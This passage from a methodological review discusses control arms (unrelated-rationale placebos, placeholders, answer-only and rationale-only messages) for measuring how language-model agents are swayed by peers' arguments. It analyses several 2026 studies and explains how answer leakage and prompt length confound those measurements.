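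To see when this holds, let $a$ be accuracy with no peer text, $d$ the effect of any extra text of that length, $t$ the benefit of transferred methods, and $r$ the effect of relevant peer content. Then

$$A_{\text{debate}} - A_{\text{placebo}} = (a + d + r) - (a + d + t) = r - t.$$

If $t$ is zero or positive, the difference is never larger than $r$, so a gain for debate is a cautious estimate. But debate scored below the placebo in five of the six rows, and the same bias can exaggerate a loss. Qwen's deficit of 4.4 points on GSM-Hard could mean that its peers' messages did harm, or that they did nothing and the unrelated arithmetic helped by 4.4 points. The researchers accept that transferred arithmetic may have contributed here, and they conclude only that relevant rationales were no more useful than irrelevant ones, which the data support.

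The argument also requires $t$ not to be negative, but reasoning about the wrong problem can mislead as well as help. Ministral's 17-point loss could come from length or from the content of the unrelated solutions, and the design does not separate these.

It also requires $d$ to be the same in both arms. Each agent received the same number of rationales in both, but the unrelated ones were shorter. By the published token counts, they added only 63% to 86% as much text to the prompts as the real ones. (These counts may be unreliable, because the average output lengths for self-correction and the placebo are identical in all six settings, which would be a strange coincidence in separate runs.) If long prompts lower accuracy, the placebo captures only part of that effect, and the comparison attributes the rest to the peers' content.

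The researchers suggest random tokens or shuffled sentences as a stricter baseline for future work. Either would remove the transferred methods but make the text much less like a peer's message.

### A placeholder in a two-agent handoff

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, used a placeholder to study a simpler arrangement, in which one agent drafts an answer and passes it to a second agent, which gives the final answer. They varied whether the second agent saw the first agent's message or "N/A" in the reasoning and answer fields, and whether it had its own evidence. The evidence was passages containing the answer or, for database queries, a description of the database.

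For each evidence condition $s$, the value of the message is the difference in accuracy between the two prompts, and the interaction $\Gamma$ measures how much of that value disappears when the receiver has evidence:

$$\tau(s) = A_{\text{message}}(s) - A_{\text{placeholder}}(s), \qquad \Gamma = \tau(\text{no evidence}) - \tau(\text{evidence}).$$

With GPT-4o-mini as both peer and receiver, the scores (in %) were:

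| Benchmark | Questions | No evidence: placeholder | No evidence: message | Evidence: placeholder | Evidence: message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD (database queries) | 150 | 4.7 | 31.3 | 38.7 | 40.0 |
| MuSiQue | 160 | 14.6 | 52.5 | 46.2 | 53.9 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 120 | 25.7 | 72.3 | 52.4 | 74.1 |
| HotpotQA | 200 | 33.1 | 67.4 | 72.9 | 67.2 |
| DROP | 120 | 14.2 | 86.0 | 63.6 | 86.8 |

On HotpotQA, where the questions require facts from several passages, the message raised the score of a receiver with no evidence by 34.3 points and lowered the score of one with evidence by 5.7, so the difference, $\Gamma$, is 40.0. $\Gamma$ was positive in all 25 pairings of five receivers with five benchmarks. Gong and colleagues treat this as a check on the design rather than a discovery, because a receiver that can barely answer alone will naturally gain more from help.

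The harm occurs on questions that the receiver answered correctly from its own evidence in at least two of three runs without a message. The message changed 297 of 2,667 such correct answers to wrong ones (11.1%). The highest rate was 32%, for Kimi-K2.6 on BIRD.

The placeholder does not match the length of the peer messages it replaces. On HotpotQA, those messages averaged 1,241 characters, while "N/A" has three. On BIRD, the placeholder also makes the prompt contradict itself, because the instructions state that another agent "produced a draft SQLite query" but the space for the draft contains "(no upstream analysis was provided)".

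These weaknesses matter less because Gong and colleagues also checked which wrong answer the receiver gave. In 77 of the 82 cases they audited, it was the peer's answer. A longer prompt could make a model less accurate, but it would not steer the model toward one particular mistake. A crude placebo can therefore be good enough when the experiment measures adoption of a specific answer, but it usually isn't when the experiment measures only accuracy.

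There is still the possibility, raised by the no-peer results, that the receiver would have drifted to that answer anyway. The researchers' test of the peer's label also deals with this. They took HotpotQA questions that the receiver could answer alone and the peer had got wrong, and varied only how the prompt introduced the peer's draft. The number of correct answers lost was:

| Introduction to the draft | GPT-4o-mini (of 64) | DeepSeek-V3.2 (of 64) | Kimi-K2.6 (of 70) |
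|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder, no draft | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "A teammate" | 17 | 10 | 3 |
| "An unverified tool" | 16 | 8 | 3 |
| No source given | 18 | 10 | 6 |
| Teammate, with a note that the evidence takes precedence | 16 | 7 | 4 |

The top row serves as a duplicate no-peer arm. With a placeholder instead of a draft, at most one answer in each group changed from right to wrong, so drift can explain very few of the 17 or 10 correct answers lost when the peer's message was present. The differences between the labels were not significant for any model. The effect on these questions can therefore be explained without deference to a teammate, though Kimi changed too few answers to show whether this holds for that model.

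Two other controls address re-examination and order. To check whether a second look at the question explained the effect, the researchers used the same two-step review prompt in both versions, with the peer's message in one and the placeholder in the other. On HotpotQA questions that the peer had got wrong, GPT-4o-mini was right with the placeholder and wrong with the message 34 times, and the reverse happened 5 times. The corresponding counts were 9 and 0 for DeepSeek and 4 and 0 for Kimi, though the difference for Kimi was not significant.

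To test whether receivers followed the message only because it came first, the researchers had them answer from the evidence before seeing the message. Answering first did not protect receivers from wrong messages on any of the four question-answering benchmarks.

The placeholder removes the peer's position and its argument together, so comparing against it cannot separate their effects. A receiver that copied the wrong answer may have followed the reasoning or reacted only to the answer line. The 11.1% is good evidence that the message had an effect, but it does not show that the argument persuaded the receiver.

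### Separating a message's presence from its content

Unrelated messages are especially useful as controls when nobody can read the real ones, as in systems where agents pass each other internal states instead of text. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) examined one such system, LatentMAS, in which the receiver gets part of the sender's key-value cache, the stored intermediate results that a model uses to generate each new token. A higher score with such a message doesn't show whether the receiver used the information in it.

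They compared the real message with no message and with a message that the same sender had produced for a different question in the same test set, of about the same length. The total effect on accuracy $A$ then splits exactly into an effect of having any such message and an effect of having the right one:

$$A_{\text{real}} - A_{\text{none}} = (A_{\text{unrelated}} - A_{\text{none}}) + (A_{\text{real}} - A_{\text{unrelated}}).$$

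They ran this on two sizes of Qwen3 with two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and the harder MATH-500, and with the science questions of ARC-Challenge. The effects, in percentage points, were:

| Benchmark and model | Questions | Total effect | Unrelated message | Added by the right content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 100 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 60 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
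| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 60 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 40 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-4B | 80 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-8B | 40 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

In the first row, receiving a message at all lowered accuracy by about six points, and the right content restored most of that loss. Comparing only the message with no message would therefore suggest that communication made no difference. On MATH-500, by contrast, a message about a different problem still produced more than half of the smaller model's gain and about four fifths of the larger model's.

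The samples are small. Zhang and Emu ran MATH-500 only once, and the 95% interval for the smaller model's content effect there runs from 0.42 to 12.50 points. None of the ARC-Challenge effects is distinguishable from zero. To call a content effect negligible, the researchers required its whole interval, not just the estimate, to lie within one point of zero, and no interval was narrow enough.

It is unclear why a message about the wrong problem should help. The sender's processing adds computation, which may be enough, or a message about another problem from the same benchmark may supply a useful method, as with the coat and the tank. To test the second possibility, Zhang and Emu define another comparison, in which the message comes from a different benchmark. If the benefit is smaller with that message, some of the original benefit came from the transferred method.

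They also had the receiver produce a message for itself with the same amount of computation. On GSM8K with the 4B model, the real message scored 5.17 points above an unrelated one and 2.00 points below the self-made one, though the second difference could be chance. So relevant content can help even when no other agent supplies it. The equivalent in a text debate would be to replace the peer's message with a second solution from the receiver itself.

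This audit uses noise and scrambled messages only as diagnostics. Zhang and Emu follow earlier research on model internals, which preferred realistic replacements because artificial ones can give the model inputs unlike those it normally handles. Bertalanič and Fortuna take the opposite approach and propose a random-token baseline. For a study of persuasion, the realistic placebo seems the better main control, because the aim is to measure what a peer's argument adds to a message that otherwise looks the same. Random text is still worth including when the model might carry a method over from the placebo to the question, which is a serious worry in arithmetic.

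### Empty reasons and the choice of placebo

Experiments on people give a reason to keep the form of an argument in at least one placebo. In the best-known experiment from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), a person asked to use a copying machine ahead of someone else and gave a real reason, no reason, or an empty "placebic" one (having to make copies). When the request was small, the empty reason worked almost as well as the real one. If the experiment had compared only a real reason with none, an effect that came mostly from the reason's form would have looked like an effect of its content.

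There is disagreement about how far people ignore the content of reasons. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), a partial replication by Folkes in four studies, used the same approach at copying machines. In its first study, with 82 participants, compliance varied with the kind of reason given. *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a critical blog post, counted 1,514 citations of the original study and noted that applied journals often repeat its result without scepticism. For agent experiments, the design matters more than the psychological claim. If the form of a reason can influence a receiver, an experimenter needs an arm that keeps the form but removes the substance, such as an unrelated rationale or generic text presented as a peer's argument.

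An experimenter who has settled on a type of placebo still has to match it to the real message:

- Keep the number of peers, their labels and order, and the instructions the same in both arms.
- Measure length after building the prompts. Using the same number of rationales did not give equal lengths in the ten-agent debate.
- Exclude unrelated problems that use the same method, and remove final answers that could be read as options on the current question.
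- Report how many outputs have no readable answer in each arm. When Bertalanič and Fortuna limited outputs to 350 tokens on MMLU-Hard, 26.7% of Llama's answers were unreadable with unrelated rationales, compared with 7.3% in debate. (The MMLU-Hard accuracies given earlier come from runs with a limit of 1,024 tokens.)

Even a well-matched text may have some effect of its own, which changes the estimate because the experimenter subtracts the placebo result from the result for the real message. In *Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*, Porter and Velez (2021) found that survey researchers use placebos inconsistently. They argue that researchers seldom know exactly which incidental effects a placebo is correcting for, and so should average over many placebo texts rather than rely on one. They generated their texts with GPT-2, an early language model. In an experiment on student loans, for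 example, some participants read an argument against forgiving the debt, while the placebo group read one of the generated texts.

The benefit of averaging is easy to calculate. Suppose placebo texts differ in how much they change the adoption rate, with standard deviation $s$, and an experimenter spreads $J$ randomly chosen texts evenly over $N$ questions. If $v$ is the variance of the outcome between questions, the variance of the placebo arm's average is roughly

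$$\frac{s^2}{J} + \frac{v}{N}.$$

Adding questions reduces only the second term. If $s$ is 4 percentage points, an experiment with a single filler passage has a standard error of at least 4 points regardless of the number of questions, which is as large as several of the effects in this section. With 16 passages, the minimum falls to 1 point. A fixed "N/A" has the same weakness as a single passage, while shuffled rationales avoid most of it because each question gets a different text. Zhang and Emu averaged four unrelated messages for every question to reduce the influence of any one unlucky pairing.

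## Answer-only arms: the effect of a peer's position and of who the peer is

In the tank problem, an answer-only arm would cut the peer's message from two sentences of arithmetic and an answer to just "Answer: C".

Batra and colleagues build the answer-only arm by replacing each peer's saved response with its final-answer line. If agents were instead asked for a bare answer, they might choose different options from those they reached after reasoning, and the arms would then differ in position as well as argument. The experimenter also has to keep every peer in the prompt, including those that agree with the receiver. If one peer chose C and another chose B, omitting the second would hide support for B, and the number of supporters made a very large difference in the tests by Hao and colleagues.

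On Qwen3.5-9B, a peer's bare answers raised the adoption margin by 0.59 logits over its no-peer value, which multiplies the odds of the peer's answer against the receiver's own by about 1.8. The effect was 1.01 logits on knowledge and reasoning questions, 0.60 on questions about values and 0.25 on safety questions. Among narrower categories, it ranged from 2.1 logits on academic reasoning problems to about zero on tests of deception, so an estimate from one benchmark is a poor predictor of the effect on another.

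### A bare answer can be good evidence

A bare answer may move a receiver as social pressure or, as noted earlier, as evidence. How strong that evidence is depends on how often the peer is right. Suppose a question has $k$ options, the peer is right with probability $a$, and its wrong answers are spread evenly over the other options. When the peer answers C, the evidence for C over B is

$$\frac{P(\text{peer answers C} \mid \text{C is right})}{P(\text{peer answers C} \mid \text{B is right})} = \frac{a(k-1)}{1-a}.$$

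For a peer that is right 70% of the time on four-option questions, this ratio is 7. A receiver that gave B a probability of 0.60 and C a probability of 0.20 started with odds of three to one against C. After reading the peer's bare answer of C, it should have odds of seven to three in favour of C and switch. A peer that guesses at random has a ratio of 1, so its answer should not change the receiver's odds.

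By this formula, a shift of 0.59 logits would be appropriate for a peer that is right about 38% of the time on four-option questions, or 64% on two-option ones. That doesn't show that Qwen gives its peers too little weight, because the prompt contains two peers, one of which may agree with the receiver. The formula also assumes that a peer's mistakes are unrelated to the receiver's, which is unlikely because both peers are copies of the receiver.

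The ambiguity about what causes the answer-only effect doesn't interfere with measuring persuasion, because the experimenter subtracts the whole effect either way. It matters when a researcher calls the effect "conformity" and treats it as a fault. In that case, it helps to add a condition that presents the same answer without attributing it to anyone, and to vary what the prompt discloses about the peer's competence.

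### Claims with and without an owner

Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, used the first approach. They gave four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters 500 questions from each of three benchmarks: TruthfulQA, which tests for common false beliefs, MMLU-Pro and the science questions of ARC-Challenge. The models answered in one to three sentences instead of choosing a letter, and then answered again. Before the second answer, the prompt added one of these:

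- **No peer:** nothing.
- **Content-only:** a claim introduced as "other candidate answer text", with no sign that anyone believes it.
- **Repetition:** the same text six times, still without an owner.
- **Peer-presented:** statements from six named people, such as "Julia: I think this answer is...", with no reasons. In half of these trials, one of the six also had a title, such as "team leader".

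The claims were all correct, all the same wrong answer, or half of each. To score the free-text answers, the researchers used a classifier that estimates the probability that an answer supports the chosen wrong claim. They call the average of these probabilities false endorsement. For the no-peer and peer-presented conditions it was (in %):

| Before the second answer | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro | ARC-Challenge |
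|---|---|---|---|
| No peers | 14.2 | 14.3 | 14.6 |
| Six people, all correct | 9.0 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| Three correct, three wrong | 17.5 | 15.9 | 17.2 |
| Six people, all wrong | 32.6 | 32.5 | 35.0 |

Six unsupported assertions more than doubled false endorsement on every benchmark. When three people made the same wrong claim and three contradicted them, false endorsement rose by only 1.6 to 3.3 points. The results of an answer-only arm could therefore vary widely if it changed the balance of opinion among the peers.

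Guerra and colleagues conclude that wrong peers mislead agents much more than correct peers help them. Part of that difference comes from their measure, false endorsement, which starts at about 14%. Correct peers can therefore lower it by at most 14 points, while wrong peers can raise it by up to 86. On TruthfulQA, they also used a classifier to score truthfulness. By that measure, correct peers helped slightly more than wrong peers harmed, with the score rising from 0.802 to 0.911 with correct peers and falling to 0.710 with wrong ones.

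The titles had a surprisingly large effect. On TruthfulQA, the false endorsement rate was 14.2% with no peers, 25.5% with six wrong people without titles, and 39.7% when one of the six had a title. Titles made almost no difference when the six people were right or divided.

There is less evidence on ownership itself, because Guerra and colleagues do not report false endorsement for the content-only and repetition conditions. They compare these with the peer-presented condition using ratings from other language models, which scored each new answer from 1 to 5 without seeing what the agent had read. Repeating the claim changed the average rating by at most about 0.02 points. Attributing it to named people lowered the rating by 0.07 points on TruthfulQA, 0.14 on MMLU-Pro and 0.15 on ARC-Challenge, and adding a title lowered it by a further 0.03 to 0.04.

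So a claim seems to have more influence when it is presented as someone's view, while repeating it seems to have little effect. The differences are small, though, and the averages appear to combine trials with correct and wrong claims. If names made agents more likely to follow any claim, gains from correct claims would offset some of the losses from wrong ones. The researchers also point out that the named version adds names, frames the claims as people's views, and changes the apparent number of speakers, all at once.

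### Labels, titles and track records

Batra and colleagues studied attribution with messages that contained reasoning, so their results apply to the source of an argued message, not of a bare answer. In the relabelling test mentioned earlier, they swapped the receiver's own previous response with a disagreeing peer's but left the labels in place, so each response appeared under the other's label. Separately, they varied whether the response labelled as the receiver's own came before or after the others.

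In another experiment, a short description introduced the peer as either a tenured professor in the field or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. All six descriptions had the same number of tokens. The effects on the adoption margin, in logits, were:

| Change | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer's text labelled as the receiver's own | +0.749 | +1.086 | +1.302 |
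| Same text moved to another place in the prompt | −0.019 | +0.024 | −0.032 |
| Professor instead of member of the public (record unknown) | +0.077 | +0.011 | +0.793 |
| Strong instead of poor record (member of the public) | +0.560 | +0.876 | +1.905 |

In the first row, the peer's text gained the "own" label and the receiver's real answer lost it. On Qwen, these two changes together had a larger effect than a bare answer did. An experimenter who removes the peer's reasons should therefore keep the label on the receiver's own previous answer, because a template that drops it in one arm could create a bigger difference than the one under study.

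Track record mattered more than status in all three models. A professor with a poor record was less influential than a peer with no description, by 0.20 logits on Qwen and nearly one logit on the other two models. Among peers with a poor record, being a professor made no measurable difference on Qwen and reduced the peer's influence on Llama and Gemma.

This is roughly what a receiver would do if it treated messages as evidence. A peer's record on similar questions is direct evidence about $a$, the probability that the peer is right, while a title is only indirect evidence. The sizes of the two effects are harder to compare, because the contrast between a strong and a poor record and the contrast between a professor and a member of the public have no common scale. Records that differed less would presumably have had a smaller effect.

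The small effect of status on Qwen and Llama looks inconsistent with the large effect of a title in the TruthfulQA experiment. The difference might arise because "team leader" denotes rank in an organization while "professor" denotes expertise, or because the models and measures differ. Perhaps most importantly, the peers in the TruthfulQA experiment gave no reasons, and a receiver with no argument to assess may rely more on who is speaking. Testing this would require varying both titles and reasons in one experiment.

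### Disagreement without an alternative answer

*Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) used a message with even less information. Language models played a senior associate at an audit firm and first estimated a balance in a fictional client's accounts, such as the allowance for debts that customers may not pay. A follow-up message then reported that someone considered the estimate too high or too low. It gave no figure or reason, stated that no further information was available, and asked the agent to reconsider.

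The challengers were people rather than other language models: the engagement partner (the agent's superior), a fellow senior associate, a reviewer from another audit firm, or the client's chief financial officer. Wang deliberately left out arguments because an argument for a higher estimate would contain different information from an argument for a lower one.

There were two controls. The neutral control thanked the agent and asked it to confirm its assessment or revise it if appropriate, much like a no-peer arm. The filler control added an irrelevant sentence to the challenge, such as a note that a team meeting had moved to Thursday, to match the length of another version in which the challenger hinted at a promotion or a job. A content-free placebo would instead replace the challenge.

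Wang measured movement as a percentage of the gap between the client's recorded figure and the audit team's expectation. The experiment covered twelve settings, each a model at one level of reasoning, with 9,050 follow-up trials in total. For six of the settings, the average movement beyond that in the neutral control was:

| Setting | Partner | Fellow associate | External reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
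| GPT-6 Astra | +1.4 | −2.8 | −2.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +11.5 | +3.5 | +3.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +4.7 | +2.9 | +0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +24.1 | −0.9 | +1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +25.1 | +9.2 | +12.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning on | +66.9 | +32.4 | +56.5 |

None of Astra's differences is distinguishable from zero. The partner's challenge caused significantly more movement than the neutral control in nine of the twelve settings, and the fellow associate's and external reviewer's challenges each did so in seven. After correction for multiple tests, these counts fall to eight for the partner, three for the fellow associate and six for the external reviewer.

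The neutral control is an imperfect match because it lacks the explicit request to reconsider, and that wording alone changed answers in the tests by Hao and colleagues. The chief financial officer's challenge does include the request, and it differs from the partner's only in the role named. When this officer called the estimate too high, which would favour the client, the OpenAI models, Opus and Sonnet did not lower it in any trial, so a request to reconsider was not enough to bring these models' estimates down.

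Wang concludes that the agents distinguish challengers with a stake in the outcome from those without one. This too is compatible with treating disagreement as evidence, since an interested party's objection is weaker evidence. But Wang also argues that any influence on an agent must be informational, because the agent has nothing to gain or lose. That doesn't follow, because training that rewards agreement, which Wang cites as a cause of models' deference to users, could make a model yield without treating the disagreement as evidence.

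The direction of the challenge also mattered. The OpenAI models and Opus sometimes raised their estimates when a challenger said they were too low, but almost never lowered them when a challenger said they were too high. Sonnet, Haiku and Gemma moved both ways. Experimenters whose peers all pushed in one direction could find a substantial effect or none from the same model, depending on which direction they chose. An answer-only arm on numerical questions therefore needs peers both above and below the receiver's answer.

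The filler result is the most useful for designing an arm. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the challenge reduced movement in every setting, significantly in seven, and the pooled estimates imply an average reduction of about six points. Wang replaced an earlier filler for the partner, which said the working papers were in good order, because it implied approval and reduced movement by itself.

These results suggest that padding a bare answer to the length of the full message can make the answer less persuasive. If so, subtracting the padded arm from the full-message arm overstates the argument's effect. Running the answer-only arm both with and without padding gives a range for that effect.

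### The same number in different words

Even a prompt that gives only a peer's position has to word it somehow. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) tested how much this wording affects eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a conversation in which the model appeared to have already stated its credence in a claim (the probability it assigns to the claim being true). The user then reported a peer's credence, and the model gave its own credence again. Dhayalkar combined seven earlier credences with seven peer credences for 45 claims, and presented each peer credence in a neutral, assertive, hedged or verbose message. A control omitted the peer.

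If the model's credence moves from $x$ to $x'$ after it reads a peer's credence $x_p$, the weight it gives the peer is

$$\lambda = \frac{x' - x}{x_p - x}.$$

A model that moves from 35% to 65% after reading a peer's 95% has a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the model did not move, and a weight of 1 means it adopted the peer's number. Depending on the model, 4.7% to 24.2% of updates had a negative weight, which Dhayalkar describes as active repulsion from the peer.

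However, the formula measures movement from the earlier credence, not from the credence the model gives when asked again with no peer. A model that tends to lower its credence on a second request will therefore seem repelled by any peer with a higher credence. A related result in the same paper shows that this drift can matter. There, 22% to 68% of updates fell outside the range between the model's earlier credence and the peer's, but only 4% to 38% did so in the direction opposite to the model's no-peer drift.

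The wording changed the weight for most models, and the pattern did not follow message length. To see what this might do over repeated exchanges, Dhayalkar fitted a function to each model's measurements and used it to simulate 10,000 agents for 30 rounds. The simulations were identical except for the wording. For four of the models, the final average credence was:

| Model | Neutral | Assertive | Hedged | Verbose |
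|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.445 | 0.299 | 0.607 | 0.495 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.763 | 0.481 | 0.488 | 0.732 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.543 | 0.350 | 0.494 | 0.542 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.626 | 0.480 | 0.389 | 0.655 |

For all eight models, the verbose wording ended within about 0.10 of the neutral one. The assertive wording ended lower than neutral for seven of the eight, often by much more than 0.10. How confident a message sounds therefore seems to matter more than how long it is. But these figures are a poor measure of one message's effect, because small differences compound over 30 rounds. They also come from a simulation, and Dhayalkar ran groups of real agents only with the neutral wording.

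Arguments usually express confidence, which complicates comparison with an answer-only arm. If the full message ends with "so it must be C" and the answer-only message is "Answer: C", the arms differ in stated confidence as well as in reasons. Using the same answer line in both arms removes part of this difference, but confident phrases inside the argument remain. The experimenter can check how much such phrases matter by running the answer-only arm twice, once with the plain line and once with "The answer is definitely C". If the two versions move receivers about equally, stated confidence is unlikely to explain why the full message moves them further.

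## Rationale-only arms: keeping the reasoning and removing the answer

When a receiver in a rationale-only arm moves toward C, we can attribute the move to the argument only if the rationale does not leak the answer, which it often does.

In the tank problem, the receiver answered B (30 minutes, the time the whole tank takes to empty) and the peer argued for C (22.5 minutes). An experimenter could edit the peer's message in several ways:

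| Edit | Text the receiver reads | Work left for the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the final-answer line | "The tank has to lose three quarters of its 240 litres, which is 180. At 8 litres a minute, that takes 22.5 minutes." | Match 22.5 to an option |
| Mask the result too | "The tank has to lose three quarters of its 240 litres, which is 180. At 8 litres a minute, that takes [result] minutes." | Divide 180 by 8 |
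| Cut before the last step | "The tank has to lose three quarters of its 240 litres, which is 180." | Choose the last step and carry it out |
| Remove all figures | "Work out how much water has to leave the tank, then how long that takes." | Solve the problem with a hint |

If only the final line is removed, the reasoning still reveals the answer, because it includes 22.5 minutes, which is option C. The version without figures doesn't reveal the answer, but it only gives advice about method and no longer argues for an answer.

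A measure's name can mislead readers about what the receiver saw. Hao and colleagues use "reasoning-only peer adoption" for receivers that changed their answers only once they could read their peers' reasoning, but those receivers also saw the peers' answers.

### How reasoning reveals its answer

An experimenter can search a rationale for sentences that name the peer's option, repeat its wording or state its value. Sentences that rule out the other options are harder to find. Editing cannot completely hide the answer, because a complete argument determines its conclusion. A receiver that follows the tank argument as far as 180 litres at 8 litres a minute can work out the peer's answer.

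A rationale-only arm should remove anything the receiver could copy, but it can keep reasoning from which the receiver could infer the answer. If the rationale includes "22.5", the receiver can match that number to an option without needing the argument, and if it does, its change of answer shouldn't be counted as persuasion. When the receiver divides 180 by 8 itself, it has used the argument, even though it then also knows the peer's position.

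Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, measured how much receivers depend on a stated answer. They took reasoning from three stronger open-weight models, split it into ten segments of similar length, and gave progressively longer portions to four weaker models. The receiver had to answer as soon as the portion ended in one version, and could continue reasoning first in the other.

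On AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers, receivers that had to answer at once were rarely correct before the answer appeared in the text. Among runs in which the stronger model was right and the receiver answered correctly at some point, 94.5% of first correct answers came when the correct number appeared or later. When receivers could continue reasoning, 88.1% of first correct answers came before the number appeared.

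Some of those receivers could have solved the problem unaided. But Cheng and colleagues also examined 494 portions that did not contain the answer. After each one, a receiver that had failed alone answered correctly for the first time. A language model classified 235 of these portions as mainly setting out an approach and 234 as giving intermediate results. So reasoning without its answer can help if the receiver has room to complete it.

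The results differ on MMLU-Pro, where 64.4% of receivers' first correct answers came before the answer appeared, even when the receiver had to answer immediately. This is weak evidence that the reasoning helped, because receivers already knew many of the answers and had several attempts at each question. With seven random guesses among ten options, a receiver would be right at least once 52% of the time.

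Leakage can also be partial. In ZebraLogic's logic puzzles, a solution consists of many separate facts, such as who lives in which house. Under immediate answering, about 40% of the first correct answers came before the text had stated the complete solution. But when receivers first got a puzzle right, the text had already stated 83% of the facts on average. A yes-or-no test for the complete answer would not detect this partial leakage.

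### Removing the answer and checking for leaks

The simplest remedy is to cut the rationale just before it first states the answer. This cut also removes the final step of the argument, and the remaining text may look unfinished. It leaves no text if the peer began with "C is right because...".

Masking keeps the steps in place, but conspicuous gaps such as "[result]" could themselves affect the receiver. The experimenter can control for this by using the same masked rationale in the rationale-only and full-message arms and adding the answer line only to the latter, so that the arms differ only in the stated answer. Masking only the option letters is not enough, because "[option] is too long, since the tank doesn't have to empty" still identifies B.

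A separate model can do the editing instead. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026), Pal, Bau and Singh used o4-mini to remove explicit statements of the answer from reasoning before passing it to other models. A model given that instruction might still leave in a step whose result is the answer.

More extensive rewriting can damage the argument. *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer* (Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar, 2026) asked models to rewrite their own solutions with a serious error and no final answer, keeping the same length and tone. Two people and a language model judged 1,000 of the rewrites. They agreed on 925 and rated 24.5% of those incoherent (unreadable, unrelated to the question or gibberish). Because the rewrites also had to introduce an error, this figure overstates the damage from removing the answer alone.

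Whatever the method, the experimenter needs to measure how much leakage remains. One test gives a separate model the edited rationale and the options, but not the question, and asks which option the peer chose. Suppose it names the right option at a rate $q$ on questions with $k$ options, and guesses at random when the rationale reveals nothing. The share of rationales that reveal their answer is then

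$$\ell = \frac{q - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}.$$

With four options, a rate of 70% means that 60% of the rationales reveal the answer. Guesses based on the options alone may be better than chance, so the experimenter should also run the test without the rationale and use that rate in place of $1/k$.

This test overstates leakage because a capable model will divide 180 by 8, and the experimenter will count a legitimate argument as a leak. The test that Cheng and colleagues used on MMLU-Pro and ZebraLogic is more likely to understate it. They told a separate model to look only for an explicit statement of the complete correct answer, and not to solve the question or count hints. Its judgments matched theirs in all 100 cases they checked. In a debate experiment, the model would have to look for the peer's answer, whether right or wrong. Using both tests gives a lower and an upper figure for leakage.

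Researchers who evaluate written explanations met this problem earlier. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020), Hase and colleagues measured how much an explanation helps a second model predict the first model's answer. According to *REV* (2022), they sort the examples by whether the explanation leaks the answer, find the gain in accuracy within each group, and average the two gains with equal weight.

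This keeps leaking explanations from dominating the score when there are many of them, but it works only if enough explanations don't leak. In one setting of the 2020 study, on a commonsense question-answering dataset, leakage was 86%, and further training reduced it only to 75%. *RORA* (2024) points out that the score is undefined if every explanation leaks. Hase and colleagues also found that leakage was the strongest predictor of how highly people rated an explanation, so removing it may remove much of what makes an explanation seem good.

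A debate experiment could report separate effects for rationales that leak the answer and rationales that don't. However, peers may avoid committing to an answer on harder questions, so a difference between the groups could come from question difficulty. Comparing the original and masked versions of the same rationale avoids this problem because the question stays the same.

### How much influence comes from the reasoning

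Batra and colleagues built full-message, answer-only, rationale-only and no-peer arms from the same first-round messages, using cases in which at least one peer disagreed with the receiver. The effect of each version $v$ on the adoption margin $m$, and the share they attribute to reasoning, are

$$\Delta_v = m(v) - m(\text{no peer}), \qquad s = \frac{\Delta_{\text{reasoning}}}{\Delta_{\text{answer}} + \Delta_{\text{reasoning}}}.$$

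On Qwen3.5-9B, the effects in logits were:

| Questions | Full message | Answer-only | Rationale-only | Reasoning share | Sum of parts minus full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.95 | 0.59 | 1.31 | 69% | −0.05 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 2.86 | 1.01 | 1.93 | 66% | +0.08 |
| Safety | 1.23 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 72% | −0.31 |
| Values | 1.97 | 0.60 | 1.39 | 70% | +0.02 |

The 95% interval for the overall share is 67% to 72%. On Gemma-4-E4B, the share was 60% overall (57% to 63%) and 68.4% on values questions. On Llama-3.1-8B, it was 65.8% on values questions.

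The 72% share compares the effect of the reasoning alone with that of the answer alone, so it doesn't mean that reasoning accounts for 72% of the full message's effect. On safety questions, the reasoning alone produced 54% of the full effect and the answer alone produced 20%. The remaining quarter appeared only when receivers saw both.

The final column is the additivity residual, which was −0.69 on Llama and +0.43 on Gemma. It ranged from −1.06 on Llama's values questions to +1.77 on Gemma's knowledge questions. From the published figures, reasoning raised Gemma's margin by about 3.4 logits on its own but only about 3.0 when added to the answer.

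Because the residuals differ in sign, Batra and colleagues regard additivity as specific to each model and the reasoning share as the figure that carries over between models. The share is steadier, but it still varies. Gemma's share on values questions is well above its overall share, so it must be lower on other questions.

### What leakage could do to the 69%

Batra and colleagues removed only the final-answer line. They do not report masking mentions of the answer within the reasoning or measuring how often the reasoning revealed it. Their median debate prompt contained 1,668 tokens, covering the question and three responses, so the responses were long enough for a peer to name its option before the last line.

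Leakage is more of a concern here because of how they measure the margin. They read the option probabilities before the receiver writes any new reasoning. Cheng and colleagues tested a similar condition, and their receivers rarely solved AIME problems until the answer appeared.

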